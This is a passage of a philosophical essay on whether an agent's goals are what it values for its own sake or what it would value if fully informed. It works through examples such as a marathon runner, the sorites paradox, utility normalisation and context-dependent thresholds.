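| The supplement | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | No | Yes |
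| Marathon training | −0.1 × 100 = −10 | No | No |
| Close friendship | 0 | No | No |

Both criteria exclude the marathon, but for different reasons. The intrinsic-value criterion excludes it because she wants it only as a means, so it could not be a goal however much good it did her. The idealised criterion excludes it because it is a bad means. If training really raised her chance of being healthy by 0.3, as she believes, it would be worth 30 and would easily qualify as a goal by that criterion.

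By the idealised criterion, taking the supplement is one of Mara's goals even though she has never thought of it, and the race she trains for every week is not. The criterion treats something useful to her as a goal she already has. If a doctor told her about the supplement and the training tomorrow, she would probably buy the supplement and give up the training. The criterion implies that her goals would stay the same and she would only have learned what they were, whereas most people would say that her goals had changed.

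## Does full information reveal an agent's goals or replace them?

Anyone defending the idealised criterion's verdict on the marathon has to argue that Mara would learn from the facts what her goal had been all along, rather than simply give up one goal and perhaps adopt another.

### Petrol and tonic

In *Internal and external reasons* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. It seems very odd to say that he does, and natural to say that he only thinks he does. But if he drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, just as they would if the bottle had contained gin.

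Williams concludes that the man has no reason to drink it. On his account, a person has a reason to do something only if it would serve one of their motives, which can include loyalties and projects as well as desires. A motive gives no reason for an action if the motive depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think the action would serve it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on the false belief that it is gin. We could instead describe him as wanting to drink gin, in which case his desire doesn't depend on that belief, but he is mistaken about how to satisfy it.

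Describing the man as wanting gin suggests a defence of the idealised criterion, namely that his goal was a gin and tonic all along and he mistook the bottle for a way of getting one. This fits how he would probably react. After one sniff he would say that this wasn't what he wanted, not that he had changed his mind.

The defence works for this case, but it doesn't need the idealised criterion. Sobel (2009) observes in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that the man is wrong only about the means to an end he already has. With more information, he would learn how to get what he wants but would still want the same thing, so an account based only on his actual ends also implies that his goal was gin.

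### Long projects built on a false belief

In Mara's case, the same defence would be that her goal was health all along. Health is one of her goals, but that doesn't mean the marathon isn't one too. The petrol drinker is wrong about what is in his glass, whereas Mara knows what a marathon is and is wrong only about its effects. If she finishes the race, she will have done what she set out to do, even if she is less healthy afterwards.

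A closer parallel to the petrol drinker is someone who spends years serving the wrong person. In the 1490s, Perkin Warbeck claimed to be Richard, Duke of York, the younger of two princes who had disappeared in the Tower of London, and some English noblemen supported his claim to the throne. Most historians think he was an impostor. Suppose one supporter wanted only to restore the rightful heir and would have abandoned Warbeck on learning the truth. We can say that his goal was to crown the Duke of York, and that he mistook Warbeck for him.

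But it is hard to deny that crowning Warbeck was also his goal, since he raised money and risked execution for it. The king's spies needed to know that he was working for Warbeck, and would have learned much less from a report that he favoured a prince who was probably dead. The petrol drinker's wish to drink what is in the bottle lasts a minute and affects little else he does, which may be why we don't mind leaving it off a list of his goals.

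Williams's conclusion is about reasons, so it doesn't support leaving such projects off the list. He holds that a motive based on a false belief gives a person no reason to act on it. The person still has the motive, and Williams adds that acting on it is rational relative to the false belief. Likewise, Mara can have the marathon as a goal without any good reason to run it.

The idealised criterion rules out mistaken goals of this kind, because it implies that anything an agent would stop valuing on learning the facts was never a goal. A similar result is much easier to accept about what is good for a person. Someone who has left an unhappy marriage can say, "I thought marrying him would be good for me, but I was wrong." But it would be strange for Mara to say, "I thought running the marathon was my goal, but I was wrong." She would say that it was her goal and that she gave it up.

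A defender could call the marathon an "apparent" goal. But we would then have to cite apparent goals whenever we explained what misinformed people do, and most people are misinformed about something that matters to their plans. "Goal" would refer to what they would have done well to pursue rather than what they were pursuing.

### Correcting means and changing ends

Information can change an agent's ends as well as correct their beliefs about means. Williams points out that people can lose or gain a desire by imagining more concretely what it would be like to satisfy it. Suppose a man wants to run a vineyard for its own sake. If he vividly pictured the frosty nights and the unpaid bills, he might no longer want to. He would then have lost an end, whereas the petrol drinker keeps his end when he learns what is in the bottle.

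The idealised criterion is ambiguous about such cases. On a narrow reading, full information corrects the agent's beliefs about what leads to what but doesn't change what the agent values for its own sake. On a wide reading, it can change both. If the man now values running a vineyard for its own sake at 40, would value it at 0 after picturing it vividly, and has no other end that it serves, then its overall value is 40 on the narrow reading and 0 on the wide one.

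The narrow reading resembles a view Sobel attributes to Donald Hubin, which gives authority to people's actual intrinsic desires rather than the desires they would have in other circumstances. When someone gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, Hubin can treat the disappointment as a sign that they never wanted it for its own sake. On the narrow reading, an advisor needs to know only the true chances and what the agent now values for its own sake.

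Both readings give the same results for Mara, because her case stipulates what she would value with full information, and both exclude the marathon. The narrow reading avoids many of the best-known objections to idealisation, which concern how information would affect an agent's ends. But it departs from the wording of the criterion, because if learning the facts would make the man stop wanting a vineyard, he would not value a vineyard if fully informed.

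### How to present the facts, and in what order

Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy requires a person to picture the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that a person's desires may depend on which representation they use. Someone deciding whether to join the army could watch footage from a field hospital or study a table of casualty rates, and both could be accurate. They could also picture a patrol from the point of view of a soldier or a villager. The facts alone do not determine which representation is right.

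Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also raises the difficulty that what a person comes to value can depend on the order in which they learn the facts. Suppose that a young man who learned about monastic life first would come to love solitude, and would then be unmoved by what he learned about family life. If he learned about family life first, he would come to want children and be unmoved by the monastery. He ends up with the same information in both cases, so supposing him fully informed doesn't tell us which set of values to use.

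Defenders can reply that a person will usually end up with the same goals however they learn the facts, at least once they have learned enough. No one has shown this, but it is plausible for many goals. For example, it would be surprising if any accurate presentation of the facts led Mara to stop caring about her health.

Another reply is to accept some indeterminacy. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism*, an online post by the writer Gwern about objections to full-information theories, compares well-being with baldness, which has no exact boundary. The commenter suggests that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, we can conclude that neither life is better for that person. This seems sensible for the monastery and the family, since a theory of a person's good doesn't have to rank every pair of lives.

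This reply is less satisfactory as a defence of a criterion for goals. Suppose the young man is already engaged, has booked the church and is looking for a house with room for children. Having a family is clearly one of his goals. If the informed versions of him disagree about it, the criterion implies either that there is no fact of the matter or, if it requires them all to agree, that having a family isn't his goal. The indeterminacy would come from the idealisation and not from anything unsettled in his actual aims.

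### Experiencing every possible life

Some theories of a person's good require the informed self to know what each life open to the person would be like. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts this is possible. Descriptions may not be enough, because some experiences may convey information that a person can get only by having them. The informed self might therefore have to live each life, or come close to doing so.

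*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs two ways this could happen. In the *serial* version, the informed self lives the lives one after another and remembers them all. But earlier lives affect what later ones are like. In Sobel's example, a person who had experienced many possible first kisses could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would.

In the *amnesia* version, the informed self forgets each life before starting the next. It can have a genuine first kiss in every life, but its judgements may conflict, since it judges each life without remembering the others. The theory would need a rule for combining these judgements, and it is unclear what could justify one rule over another.

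Rosati argues further that no single advisor could appreciate very different lives. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains that choosing between lives can change a person's tastes, unlike choosing between flavours of ice cream. Someone deciding whether to be attentive to others or resolutely obtuse is also deciding which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change character so readily that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference between them.

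Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. *Against utilitarianism* reports several other replies. Beaulieu argues that a good enough memory would let an advisor appreciate different points of view. Campbell suggests comparing lives in pairs, with a points system to handle ties and inconsistent rankings, and accepts that the results would be accurate but not perfectly precise. Tupa denies that the advisor has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to assess it, because knowing facts about the life may be enough. Gwern adds that Sobel seems to require an advisor that never errs, and that no moral theory could meet that demand.

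Loeb raises more practical difficulties, such as the many lifetimes it would take to learn enough. Gwern answers that what is impossible for humans may be possible for a more powerful mind, and that the laws of human psychology apply to only one of the many kinds of mind that the laws of physics allow. This makes it easier to believe that a fully informed being could exist, but harder to see why its preferences should count as Mara's.

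These difficulties matter less for most goals than for a person's overall good. A law student's advisor can judge whether passing the exam would help her practise law without knowing what herding reindeer would be like. But other lives are still relevant to the idealised criterion if its threshold depends on what would matter most to the informed agent. Suppose that full acquaintance with music would lead Mara to value being a cellist at 20,000. A threshold of one hundredth of that value would be 200, so her health, at 100, would no longer be one of her goals. It is hard to believe that an experience she has never had could change her current goals in this way.

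### When the informed self is a stranger

Even if the informed self can exist, it may be too different from the actual person to speak for them. According to Norlin, Rosati argues that an advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks. If someone freely lists their friends' faults, for example, the advisor must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how much this hurts them. But a person without empathy may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Norlin compares them to a chocolate-hater, who has no obligation to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself is obsessed with chocolate.

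Sobel's 1994 article, as *Against utilitarianism* summarises it, raises more extreme possibilities. The informed self might go mad from the difficulty of the choices, or might find the actual person's life so pathetic that it wished the person dead. Gwern dismisses these as projections of human weaknesses onto an ideal being. An informed self without those weaknesses might still be a poor guide, because what people value may depend partly on the limits that idealisation removes.

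Railton's version of the ideal advisor partly answers this objection, because the advisor considers what it would want if it were about to take the actual person's place. This encourages it to consider what life would be like with that person's limits. But the advisor still might not share the person's concerns, since learning what humiliation is like might change anyone who had never understood it.

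Norlin offers a different reply, which is that Rosati's objections apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. An account could instead require only as much information as the person can take in, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati herself refers to ordinary conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Under such an account, the informed self would be much more like the actual one.

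Loeb objects to limiting the information to the science of a person's own day, because what is good for the person would then depend implausibly on when they live. A limit based on the person's mental capacity avoids this problem, since even the man with the infected wound in 1500 could have understood that a certain mould would cure him. But it would still exclude relevant facts that were too complicated for him to grasp.

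The worry about a changed self is more serious for goals. Suppose a bully wants to humiliate a rival and plans how to do it, but would be horrified and no longer want it if he fully grasped what the humiliation would feel like. On the wide reading of the criterion, humiliating the rival is not his goal. This result might suit a theory of the bully's good, since he may be better off without his revenge. But anyone who wanted to protect the rival would need to know that the bully was trying to humiliate him. On the narrow reading, humiliating the rival is still the bully's goal if he wants it for its own sake.

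### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers often define what is true of an actual agent by what would be true of an ideal one. Such definitions have the form "A is true if and only if B would be true if C were true". They fail when making C true would change whether A is true, a mistake known as the *conditional fallacy*. For example, a man with delusions may have good reason to see a psychiatrist. But if we define his reasons by what he would want to do if he were fully rational, the definition implies that he has no such reason, because a fully rational version of him would have no delusions to treat.

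Supposing that an agent has full information can cause the same problem, as it did for the man who wants to find out who his parents were. The ideal-advisor form deals with his case. It also allows for the goal of being surprised by the end of a novel, because an advisor who knows the ending can still want the reader to be surprised.

The advisor form separates the advisor's needs from the agent's, but the criterion still depends on the advisor's attitudes, and information can change those too. Suppose a woman suspects that her husband once had an affair and hires a detective to find out. Her advisor knows that he did, that the affair ended twenty years ago, and that learning about it would ruin their now happy marriage. The advisor might very much want her *not* to find out.

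This may well be right about what is good for her, but it is wrong about her goals, because she is paying a detective to find out. The narrow reading gives a better result only if she values knowing the truth for its own sake, strongly enough to outweigh the harm to her marriage. If she wants to know only so that she can stop worrying, and the truth would make her more miserable, even the narrow reading implies that finding out isn't her goal.

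### Enoch's challenge

The objections so far concern whether idealisation is possible and what results it would give. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies it. His targets are theories on which an agent's attitudes *make* things valuable, or give the agent reasons, rather than merely helping to find out what is valuable. He uses the analogy of checking a watch. It makes sense to replace the battery because the time does not depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and a new battery would be unnecessary. Similarly, if our desires determine what is good for us, it is unclear why we should improve them first.

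Sobel describes several justifications for idealising that Enoch considers. One is that idealised theories might give the right answers about which things are good. Enoch replies that many different theories could do so, and that a good theory needs some further rationale. Another justification is that people already try to inform themselves before deciding what is good for them. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that they believe they are discovering values that do not depend on their desires. He concedes that his argument does little damage to a theory that openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value.

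Sobel replies that information ensures that a desire is for its object as it really is. His example is a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might vary the order of the flavours, have the person cleanse their palate between samples and make sure that no toothpaste affects the first taste. They don't need to know which flavour should win. They only want the person to know what each flavour is like, which is a fact about the ice cream and the taster, not about value. Similarly, a woman who wants to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really want" something.

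He also mentions a justification in the spirit of Hume. If reason can discover facts but cannot tell people what to desire, then desires formed with full knowledge of the facts are the ones reason has influenced as much as it can. Williams proposed another justification, that anyone who deliberates rationally has a general interest in being well informed, but Sobel rejects it.

Enoch also claims that desire-based theories should start from people's *actual* desires, because their main attraction is linking a person's good to the person as they are. Sobel answers that informed desires can provide this link. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to refuse to ask just because the answer might give them unfamiliar desires. Enoch continued the exchange in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again notes that such theories usually privilege some of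 our responses over others.

Sobel's reply is persuasive about what is good for a person. The visitor who would love a restaurant's food benefits from eating there, even if they had never heard of it. The reply is less persuasive about goals, because people ascribe goals partly to explain what agents do. Sobel says that informed desires may be *capable* of motivating someone, but only actual desires do motivate them. He also grants that we can sensibly say a misinformed person wants something, even if they don't really want it in his sense. Mara's actual wish to run the marathon explains her long Sunday runs just as well, even though she would lose that wish if she talked to her doctor.

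The case for starting from actual attitudes is therefore stronger for goals than the case Enoch needed to make about value. Someone who moves from actual to informed attitudes has to rely on the other use of goals, which is to assess how well an agent is doing. But even when we assess Mara, we can say that she is succeeding at an unwise goal, which requires the marathon to be one of her goals.

### Finding goals and making them

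Some philosophers sympathetic to idealisation doubt that each person has a single informed self. Full information may not settle conflicts between the things a person values for their own sake. If a man is torn between loyalty to his family and devotion to his art, he can learn every fact about both and remain torn. We could idealise him further by supposing that he is also calm, imaginative or consistent. But a calm version of him may favour his family and a passionate version his art, and if there are no values independent of his attitudes, it is hard to say why the calm version should take priority.

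One response is to let the man's own attitudes decide which changes are improvements. But he may have no settled view about this either, or may have one he would reject if he knew more. A person who trusts only reflection that takes place within their religion, for example, may never meet the facts that would lead them to doubt it. To ask instead which kind of reflection his *informed* self would approve of, we would first have to know how to inform him. It also isn't enough that the informed self would approve of the process that produced it, since a recruit who joins a cult after weeks of isolation and lectures may approve of that process too.

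Defenders can reply that partial agreement is enough for many purposes. The informed versions of the man may disagree about his family and his art but all agree that he shouldn't spend his life counting ceiling tiles, so defenders can still show that some pursuits would be mistakes for him. Where the versions disagree, though, he may have to decide how much weight to give each, and he would then be partly creating his values instead of discovering them. Even if all the versions agreed, he could still ask whether he wanted to become that kind of person.

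This possibility affects theories of a person's good as well as criteria for goals, because both assume that the person would value something definite if informed. But it is especially hard to avoid for goals, since people often acquire goals by choosing them. Schmidtz's Kate decides to become a surgeon when she doesn't yet know what she wants to do with her life. Suppose she had already known all about surgery, law and teaching, and that some accurate ways of reflecting on them would have led her to surgery and others to teaching. Becoming a surgeon would not have been her goal before she decided on it, but it would be her goal once she had decided and enrolled in medical school, even if she had learned nothing new about surgery.

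## How much does the vagueness of "significantly" matter?

Even if every informed version of Mara agreed about how much she would value each thing, we could not use the idealised criterion to identify her goals without knowing how much value counts as significant. Her threshold of a hundredth of the value she places on health was only an example. Even an exact threshold, such as 10, is also meaningless until we know what the numbers measure.

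### Borderline cases and the sorites

A vague word has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. Mara clearly values health significantly and clearly doesn't value birdsong significantly. But if she would value a course of physiotherapy at 2, we might hesitate to say whether she would value it significantly, even though we know the exact amount.

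Vague words give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for "heap". One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), such an argument needs a series ordered along the dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first member and false of the last.

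"Valued significantly" meets these conditions. Consider a series of things that Mara would value at 100, 99.99, 99.98 and so on down to 0. She would value the first significantly. A difference of 0.01 seems too small to matter, so if she would value one thing in the series significantly, she would value the next significantly too. After 10,000 steps, we reach the absurd conclusion that she would significantly value something she values at 0. We could equally argue from the other end that she values nothing significantly, not even her health.

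Most philosophers think that one of the steps is faulty, but they disagree about how. *Epistemicists* believe there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is. *Supervaluationists* consider every admissible way of making the word precise, and count a claim as true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the admissible thresholds for Mara run from 1 to 10. Then her health is a goal, birdsong is not, and it is neither true nor false that the physiotherapy is one. It is true that the significant things end somewhere in the series, because they do on every admissible threshold, but it is not true of any particular place that they end there.

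A few philosophers, including Peter Unger, accept the paradoxical conclusion that there are no heaps. A similar view of "significantly" would imply that nobody has any goals by the idealised criterion. But the same reasoning would imply that nobody is bald, tall or old, and people use these words successfully all the time. So the paradox is not a special objection to the idealised criterion.

### What the numbers mean

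The scale of a utility function is partly arbitrary, as the scale of a thermometer is. If a function U represents an agent's preferences, then so does

U′ = *a*U + *b*, for any positive number *a* and any number *b*.

Switching to U′ multiplies the expected utility of every action by *a* and adds *b*, so the actions stay in the same order. Only the relative distances between the values matter, as Phillips-Brown (2021) explains in *What does decision theory have to do with wanting?*

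If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 50, Mara's scores of 100 for being healthy and 0 for not being healthy become 60 and 50, and the new function predicts the same choices. The supplement is worth 20 on the old scale but 0.2 × 10 = 2 on the new one. So a rule that goals are things "valued above 10" would count the supplement as a goal on the old scale but not on the new one, even though Mara hasn't changed.

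We can avoid this by dividing one difference by another:

share of *x* = (difference *x* makes to the agent's expected utility) ÷ (U(best outcome) − U(worst outcome)).

Subtracting removes *b*, and dividing removes *a*. In Mara's best outcome she has health and birdsong, worth 100.5 together, and in her worst she has neither. The supplement's share is 20 ÷ 100.5, or about 20%, and birdsong's is about 0.5%. The shares are the same on the new scale, where the supplement's is 2 ÷ 10.05, also about 20%.

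Dividing by the range amounts to setting every agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Economists call this the zero-one rule and have used it to compare different people's utilities. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* explains that such comparisons need a rule because utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka.

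The zero-one rule is controversial. According to a summary that Daniel Hausman has called accurate, he argues in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1995) that it is the only correct rule if a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. He takes its implausible results as a reason to reject that view of welfare. Weintraub replies in a critical note on the paper that Hausman fails to show that there is no other way to compare preferences.

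A criterion for goals can avoid most of this dispute, because it compares each thing only with other things that matter to the same agent. Winning an election could be a goal of two politicians if it makes up 20% of what matters to each, even if one of them cares more intensely about everything. We would need the disputed comparison of how intensely they care only to say which of them would be more disappointed to lose.

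### How the range can mislead

Suppose Mara reads about a disease far worse than anything she had imagined, and this stretches her range from about 100 to 2,000. The supplement still makes a difference of 20, but its share falls from 20% to 1%. Health's share falls from nearly 100% to 5%. If a goal needed a share of at least 10%, she would have lost both goals by reading about the disease, although she cares about her health as much as before and would still make the same choices among her old options.

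On the idealised criterion, she wouldn't have to read it. Her informed self already knows about the disease, so the supplement's share would have been 1% all along. We would have to know the worst thing that could happen to her to tell whether the supplement was one of her goals. The share measure also gives people with vivid imaginations fewer goals, and Hausman concedes a similar oddity in his own rule, which counts people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss.

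The measure fails if an agent's utilities have no upper or lower limit. Consider a doctor who values each additional life saved as much as the last, however many have already been saved. The range of the doctor's utilities is infinite, so saving a thousand lives makes up a zero share of it, and the measure implies that saving them is not one of the doctor's goals.

Restricting the range to the options at hand makes the problem worse, because anything an agent likes even faintly would become a goal whenever nothing else was at stake. For example, when Mara chooses between two flats that differ only in whether she can hear birds, the range is 0.5 and birdsong accounts for all of it.

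Other measures of spread give less weight to remote possibilities. *Statistical normalization methods* notes complaints by Amartya Sen and Andrew Sepielli that it is arbitrary to equalise the best and worst rather than, say, the average and the best. It favours the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. If Mara is equally likely to be healthy or not, ignoring birdsong, her standard deviation is 50 and the supplement is worth 40% of it. Adding the disease, at −1,900 with a chance of one in 10,000, raises the standard deviation only to about 54, and the supplement is still worth about 37% of it. But if the chance were one in a hundred, the standard deviation would be about 200 and the supplement would be worth 10% of it. What counts as Mara's goal would then depend on the dangers she faces as well as on what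 she cares about.

All of these measures also need a baseline, since a thing makes a difference only by comparison with something else. Daniel Lassiter proposes that people want what is significantly better than average. Phillips-Brown objects with the example of Ani, a vegetarian with a dangerous shellfish allergy, who is equally likely to be served ratatouille (worth 6 to her), chicken (−30) or lobster (−900). The average is −308, so chicken is much better than average, but Ani doesn't want it.

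The share measure makes the same mistake if lobster is the baseline, because getting chicken instead makes a difference of 870 in a range of 906, or 96%. If the baseline is eating nothing, at 0, chicken makes a difference of −30 and no longer counts as significant. Mara's baseline has been doing nothing new, which seems natural, but an agent in Ani's position may not have that option.

### What the agent would give up

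We could instead ask how much of some other good the agent would give up for a thing. Suppose each day of holiday is worth 2 to Mara. She would give up as many as 10 days for the supplement, 50 for her health and a quarter of a day for birdsong. These figures don't depend on the scale, because changing the unit changes the value of a day of holiday too. They also stay the same when she learns about the terrible disease, so this measure avoids the main defect of the range.

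How much Mara would give up can change when her circumstances do. If she has a baby and a day's holiday becomes worth 10 to her, she will give up only two days for the supplement, even though she cares about her health as much as before. But this change is more informative than the one the disease produced, because she will do less for her health than she used to. What an agent would give up is the better measure for explaining what it does.

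Willingness to pay is harder to use when comparing agents. A rich man may pay £1,000 for a better seat at the opera, while a poor woman can't pay £50 for medicine she badly needs. Measured in money, the seat would look more like a goal than the medicine. Time is a fairer measure here, but a retired man may have many more free hours than a surgeon. We still have to decide how many days of holiday a thing must be worth to count as a goal, so a better scale doesn't make "significantly" any less vague.

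### A vague definition of a vague notion

A defender of the idealised criterion can accept the vagueness, because "goal" is vague too. If a woman opens an Italian course every few weeks, we may be unsure both whether learning Italian is one of her goals and whether she values it significantly. A definition that is vague in the same cases as the word it defines is better than one that draws an exact boundary.

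But "goal" and "significantly" do not always have the same borderline cases. A man doing a crossword on a train clearly has the goal of finishing it, at least until he gets off. He also clearly doesn't value finishing it significantly, since he would give up almost nothing to do so and would forget the crossword at once if his phone rang. Here the criterion is too strong, and pointing out that "goal" is vague does not help.

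### Letting context set the threshold

Perhaps the crossword counts because we are talking about a train journey, not the man's life. Whether someone is "tall" also depends on the context, since a tall jockey may be a short basketball player. Phillips-Brown defends a similar theory of wanting, on which someone truly wants a thing if its expected value for them reaches a threshold that depends on the context.

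In his example, you are going out to dinner and value a pizzeria at 6, a ramen shop at 2 and a hot dog stand at −2. When you discuss which places you would be happy with, you want to go to both the pizzeria and the ramen shop. When a driver asks which way to turn, you want to go only to the pizzeria. And if you complain that neither compares with the restaurants in New York, you can truly say that you don't want to go to either. Thresholds of 1, 5 and 10, respectively, would produce these results, though your preferences don't change.

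The same flexibility would let hearing a nightingale count as one of Mara's goals when friends are planning a weekend in the country, but not when her doctor asks about her priorities. The drawback, which Phillips-Brown accepts in the case of wanting, is that what we can truly say about an agent doesn't depend on the agent alone. Mara's friends and her doctor could give different lists of her goals and both be right. A list of an agent's goals is therefore less informative than it seems if we aren't told what the list is for.

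Sometimes no threshold can capture the effect of context. Phillips-Brown, in *Desiderative Lockeanism*, describes Mo, a runner who loves winning fairly but would rather lose than cheat. He knows that he can win the next race only by cheating, so he hardly trains for it. A friend who is thinking of a fair victory can truly say that Mo wants to win, while another who is thinking of the only way he could win can truly say that he doesn't. Lowering the threshold enough to make the first claim true would also imply that Mo wants to win by cheating, which is never true. Phillips-Brown therefore lets context also determine which ways of winning are under consideration.

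Fixing the context doesn't remove the vagueness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of calling ballerinas "old" in 2024. A competent speaker going through a series of ages from 60 down to 20 could stop applying the word at 33, 32 or 31.5. On Diana Raffman's theory, each of these stopping places is permissible and arbitrary, so someone who stops elsewhere has made no mistake. Mara's friends could disagree in the same way about whether a minor pleasure counts as a goal for the weekend.

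### Goals by degree

We could avoid thresholds by saying that things are goals to different degrees. The supplement might be Mara's goal to degree 0.20 and birdsong to degree 0.005. This keeps information that a yes-or-no answer discards, and it fits how people speak of main and minor goals.

It also makes everything an agent likes into a goal to some degree. A commenter on the online summary of Hausman's article observes that a man who is five foot one is not tall at all, rather than slightly tall. Similarly, birdsong seems not to be a goal of Mara's at all. We could avoid this by setting the degree at 0 for shares below 1% and at 1 for shares above 20%, and letting it rise in between. But that would require two boundaries instead of one, each as hard to justify as the original threshold.

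A single number may also be misleading if goalhood depends on more than one thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness so that neither is redder than the other. Similarly, a man may value his children's happiness enormously but do little to promote it, and value his stamp collection much less but work on it every evening. It is unclear which is more of a goal.

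### "Most agents have this goal"

The choice between these responses matters more when someone counts how many agents have a particular goal. If the same thing has shares of 0.30, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01 for five agents, whether most of them have it as a goal depends on the cut-off.

| Cut-off | Agents who reach it | Do most of the five have the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2 | No |
| 0.05 | 3 | Yes |
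| 0.02 | 4 | Yes |

Someone who accepts the vagueness and regards all three cut-offs as admissible should say there is no definite answer. Context would settle the matter only if the purpose of the question favoured one cut-off. A charity asking which of the five would give up a tenth of what they care about would have reason to use 0.10, but a general claim about agents often has no such purpose.

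Treating goals as a matter of degree changes the question from whether agents have a goal to what degree they have it. The average share is 0.11, which is above the highest cut-off even though three of the five agents fall below it. An average of 0.11 could also come from one agent with a share of 0.55 and four with no interest. The median is more useful for a claim about *most* agents. It is 0.08 here, so most of the five have the goal if and only if the cut-off is 0.08 or lower.

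Stipulating a cut-off gives a definite answer, just as a law can make people adults at eighteen without implying that they change overnight. This is reasonable if the researcher chooses the figure before looking at the agents and reports it with the result. But readers may forget the figure. A writer could use a cut-off of 0.02 to show that most agents have a certain goal, and then argue that they will make large sacrifices for it because people make large sacrifices for their goals. The second step is plausible only with a much higher cut-off. Raffman likewise requires an argument to use a vague word in the same way in every line.

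Vagueness is harmless when no case lies near the boundary. If the five shares were 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.01 and 0.001, three agents would have the goal whichever of the three cut-offs we chose. Vagueness is also harmless when we only need to rank things, as when Mara is deciding whether to spend money on the supplement or a bird feeder. But when many agents' shares lie between the admissible cut-offs, the choice of cut-off decides the answer, and a claim that "most agents" have some goal depends partly on what its author means by "significantly". Listing the shares would be more informative than defending a cut-off.

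### Does the intrinsic-value criterion escape?

In its original form, the intrinsic-value criterion has no threshold, so the vagueness of "significantly" doesn't affect it. It may still have borderline cases, because a very faint liking can shade into indifference. But excluding birdsong requires a minimum strength of valuing, which brings back both the sorites argument and the difficulty of finding a scale. Mara's reading about the disease would shrink the share of something she values for its own sake just as much as the share of a means.

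In practice, however, the vagueness will probably cause less trouble. For Mara, any threshold between 0.5 and 100 gives the same result. But the idealised criterion also counts means, whose value varies with how much they help. A treatment that raised her chance of health by 0.05 would be worth 5 to her, one that raised it by 0.01 would be worth 1, and one that raised it by 0.002 would be worth 0.2. Most people could find dozens of small ways like these to improve their health, so on the idealised criterion many more things will fall close to any threshold we choose.

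## Does being useful to an agent make something its goal?

Many small means to health fall near the idealised criterion's threshold, but Mara's supplement, at 20, is well above it. Like penicillin in 1500, it is valuable for someone who has never thought of it. Even philosophers who think a person's good depends entirely on their attitudes can accept this, because the supplement is useful only as a means to health, which Mara already values. It is less clear that the supplement is one of her goals.

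### No attitude, indifference and rejection

An agent can fail to value a useful thing in several ways. Mara has no attitude toward the supplement. Suppose her neighbour Tom thinks it does nothing, so he is indifferent to it, and her sister Ruth thinks it damages the liver, so she rejects it. If it would help all three equally, and Tom and Ruth value health as much as Mara does, it is worth 20 to each of them.

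The three would still behave differently. If a friend left a free packet of the supplement on the table, Mara might read the label, Tom would ignore the packet and Ruth would throw it away. Learning the facts would change Tom's and Ruth's minds, whereas Mara would be forming an opinion for the first time. An observer who knew only that the supplement was useful to all three could not predict these differences.

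People can also reject a useful thing without making a mistake. A strict vegetarian may know that a supplement would improve his health and refuse it because the capsules contain gelatine. The supplement would help him get something he wants, but he won't eat gelatine to get it, and more information wouldn't change that. This differs from the harder case of a supposed good that an agent would not want for its own sake even with full information.

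### A dilemma

The intrinsic-value criterion excludes mere means, so showing that something is useful to an agent never shows that it is one of the agent's goals. Money is useful to nearly everyone, but by this criterion it is a goal only for people who, like Langton's miser, value it for its own sake.

On the idealised criterion, anything useful enough to an agent is one of its goals. But then calling the supplement Mara's goal adds nothing to the claim that it is very useful to her. It gives us no reason to expect her to buy it, and she will walk past the pharmacy tomorrow as she did today.

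Neither criterion therefore helps us predict what agents will do from what is useful to them. We would need a claim about what agents pursue, and an agent may not pursue what is useful to it.

### Useful for almost any end

Some well-known arguments start from things that are useful whatever one's ends are. The political philosopher John Rawls defined *primary goods*, such as income and basic liberties, as what a rational person wants whatever else they want. Sharadin explains in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Rawls imagines people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them what they want out of life. Rawls argues that because they can still expect to want primary goods, they would choose guaranteed rights for everyone and a way of distributing wealth that protects whoever ends up with least.

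Rawls only needs to show that each person behind the veil would prefer a larger share of primary goods to a smaller one, because they are deciding how to divide these goods. He doesn't need to show that people will pursue them. Once the veil lifts, one person may discover that he wants to be a monk and has no interest in earning an income.

Sharadin finds the same pattern in several other arguments. On one reading of Kant, people have reason to want a world in which others are disposed to help, because anyone with limited powers, whatever their goals, will sometimes need help. Some philosophers of knowledge argue that everyone has reason to believe what the evidence supports, because true beliefs are useful for almost any purpose. These arguments all conclude that agents have reason to do things that most of us would welcome.

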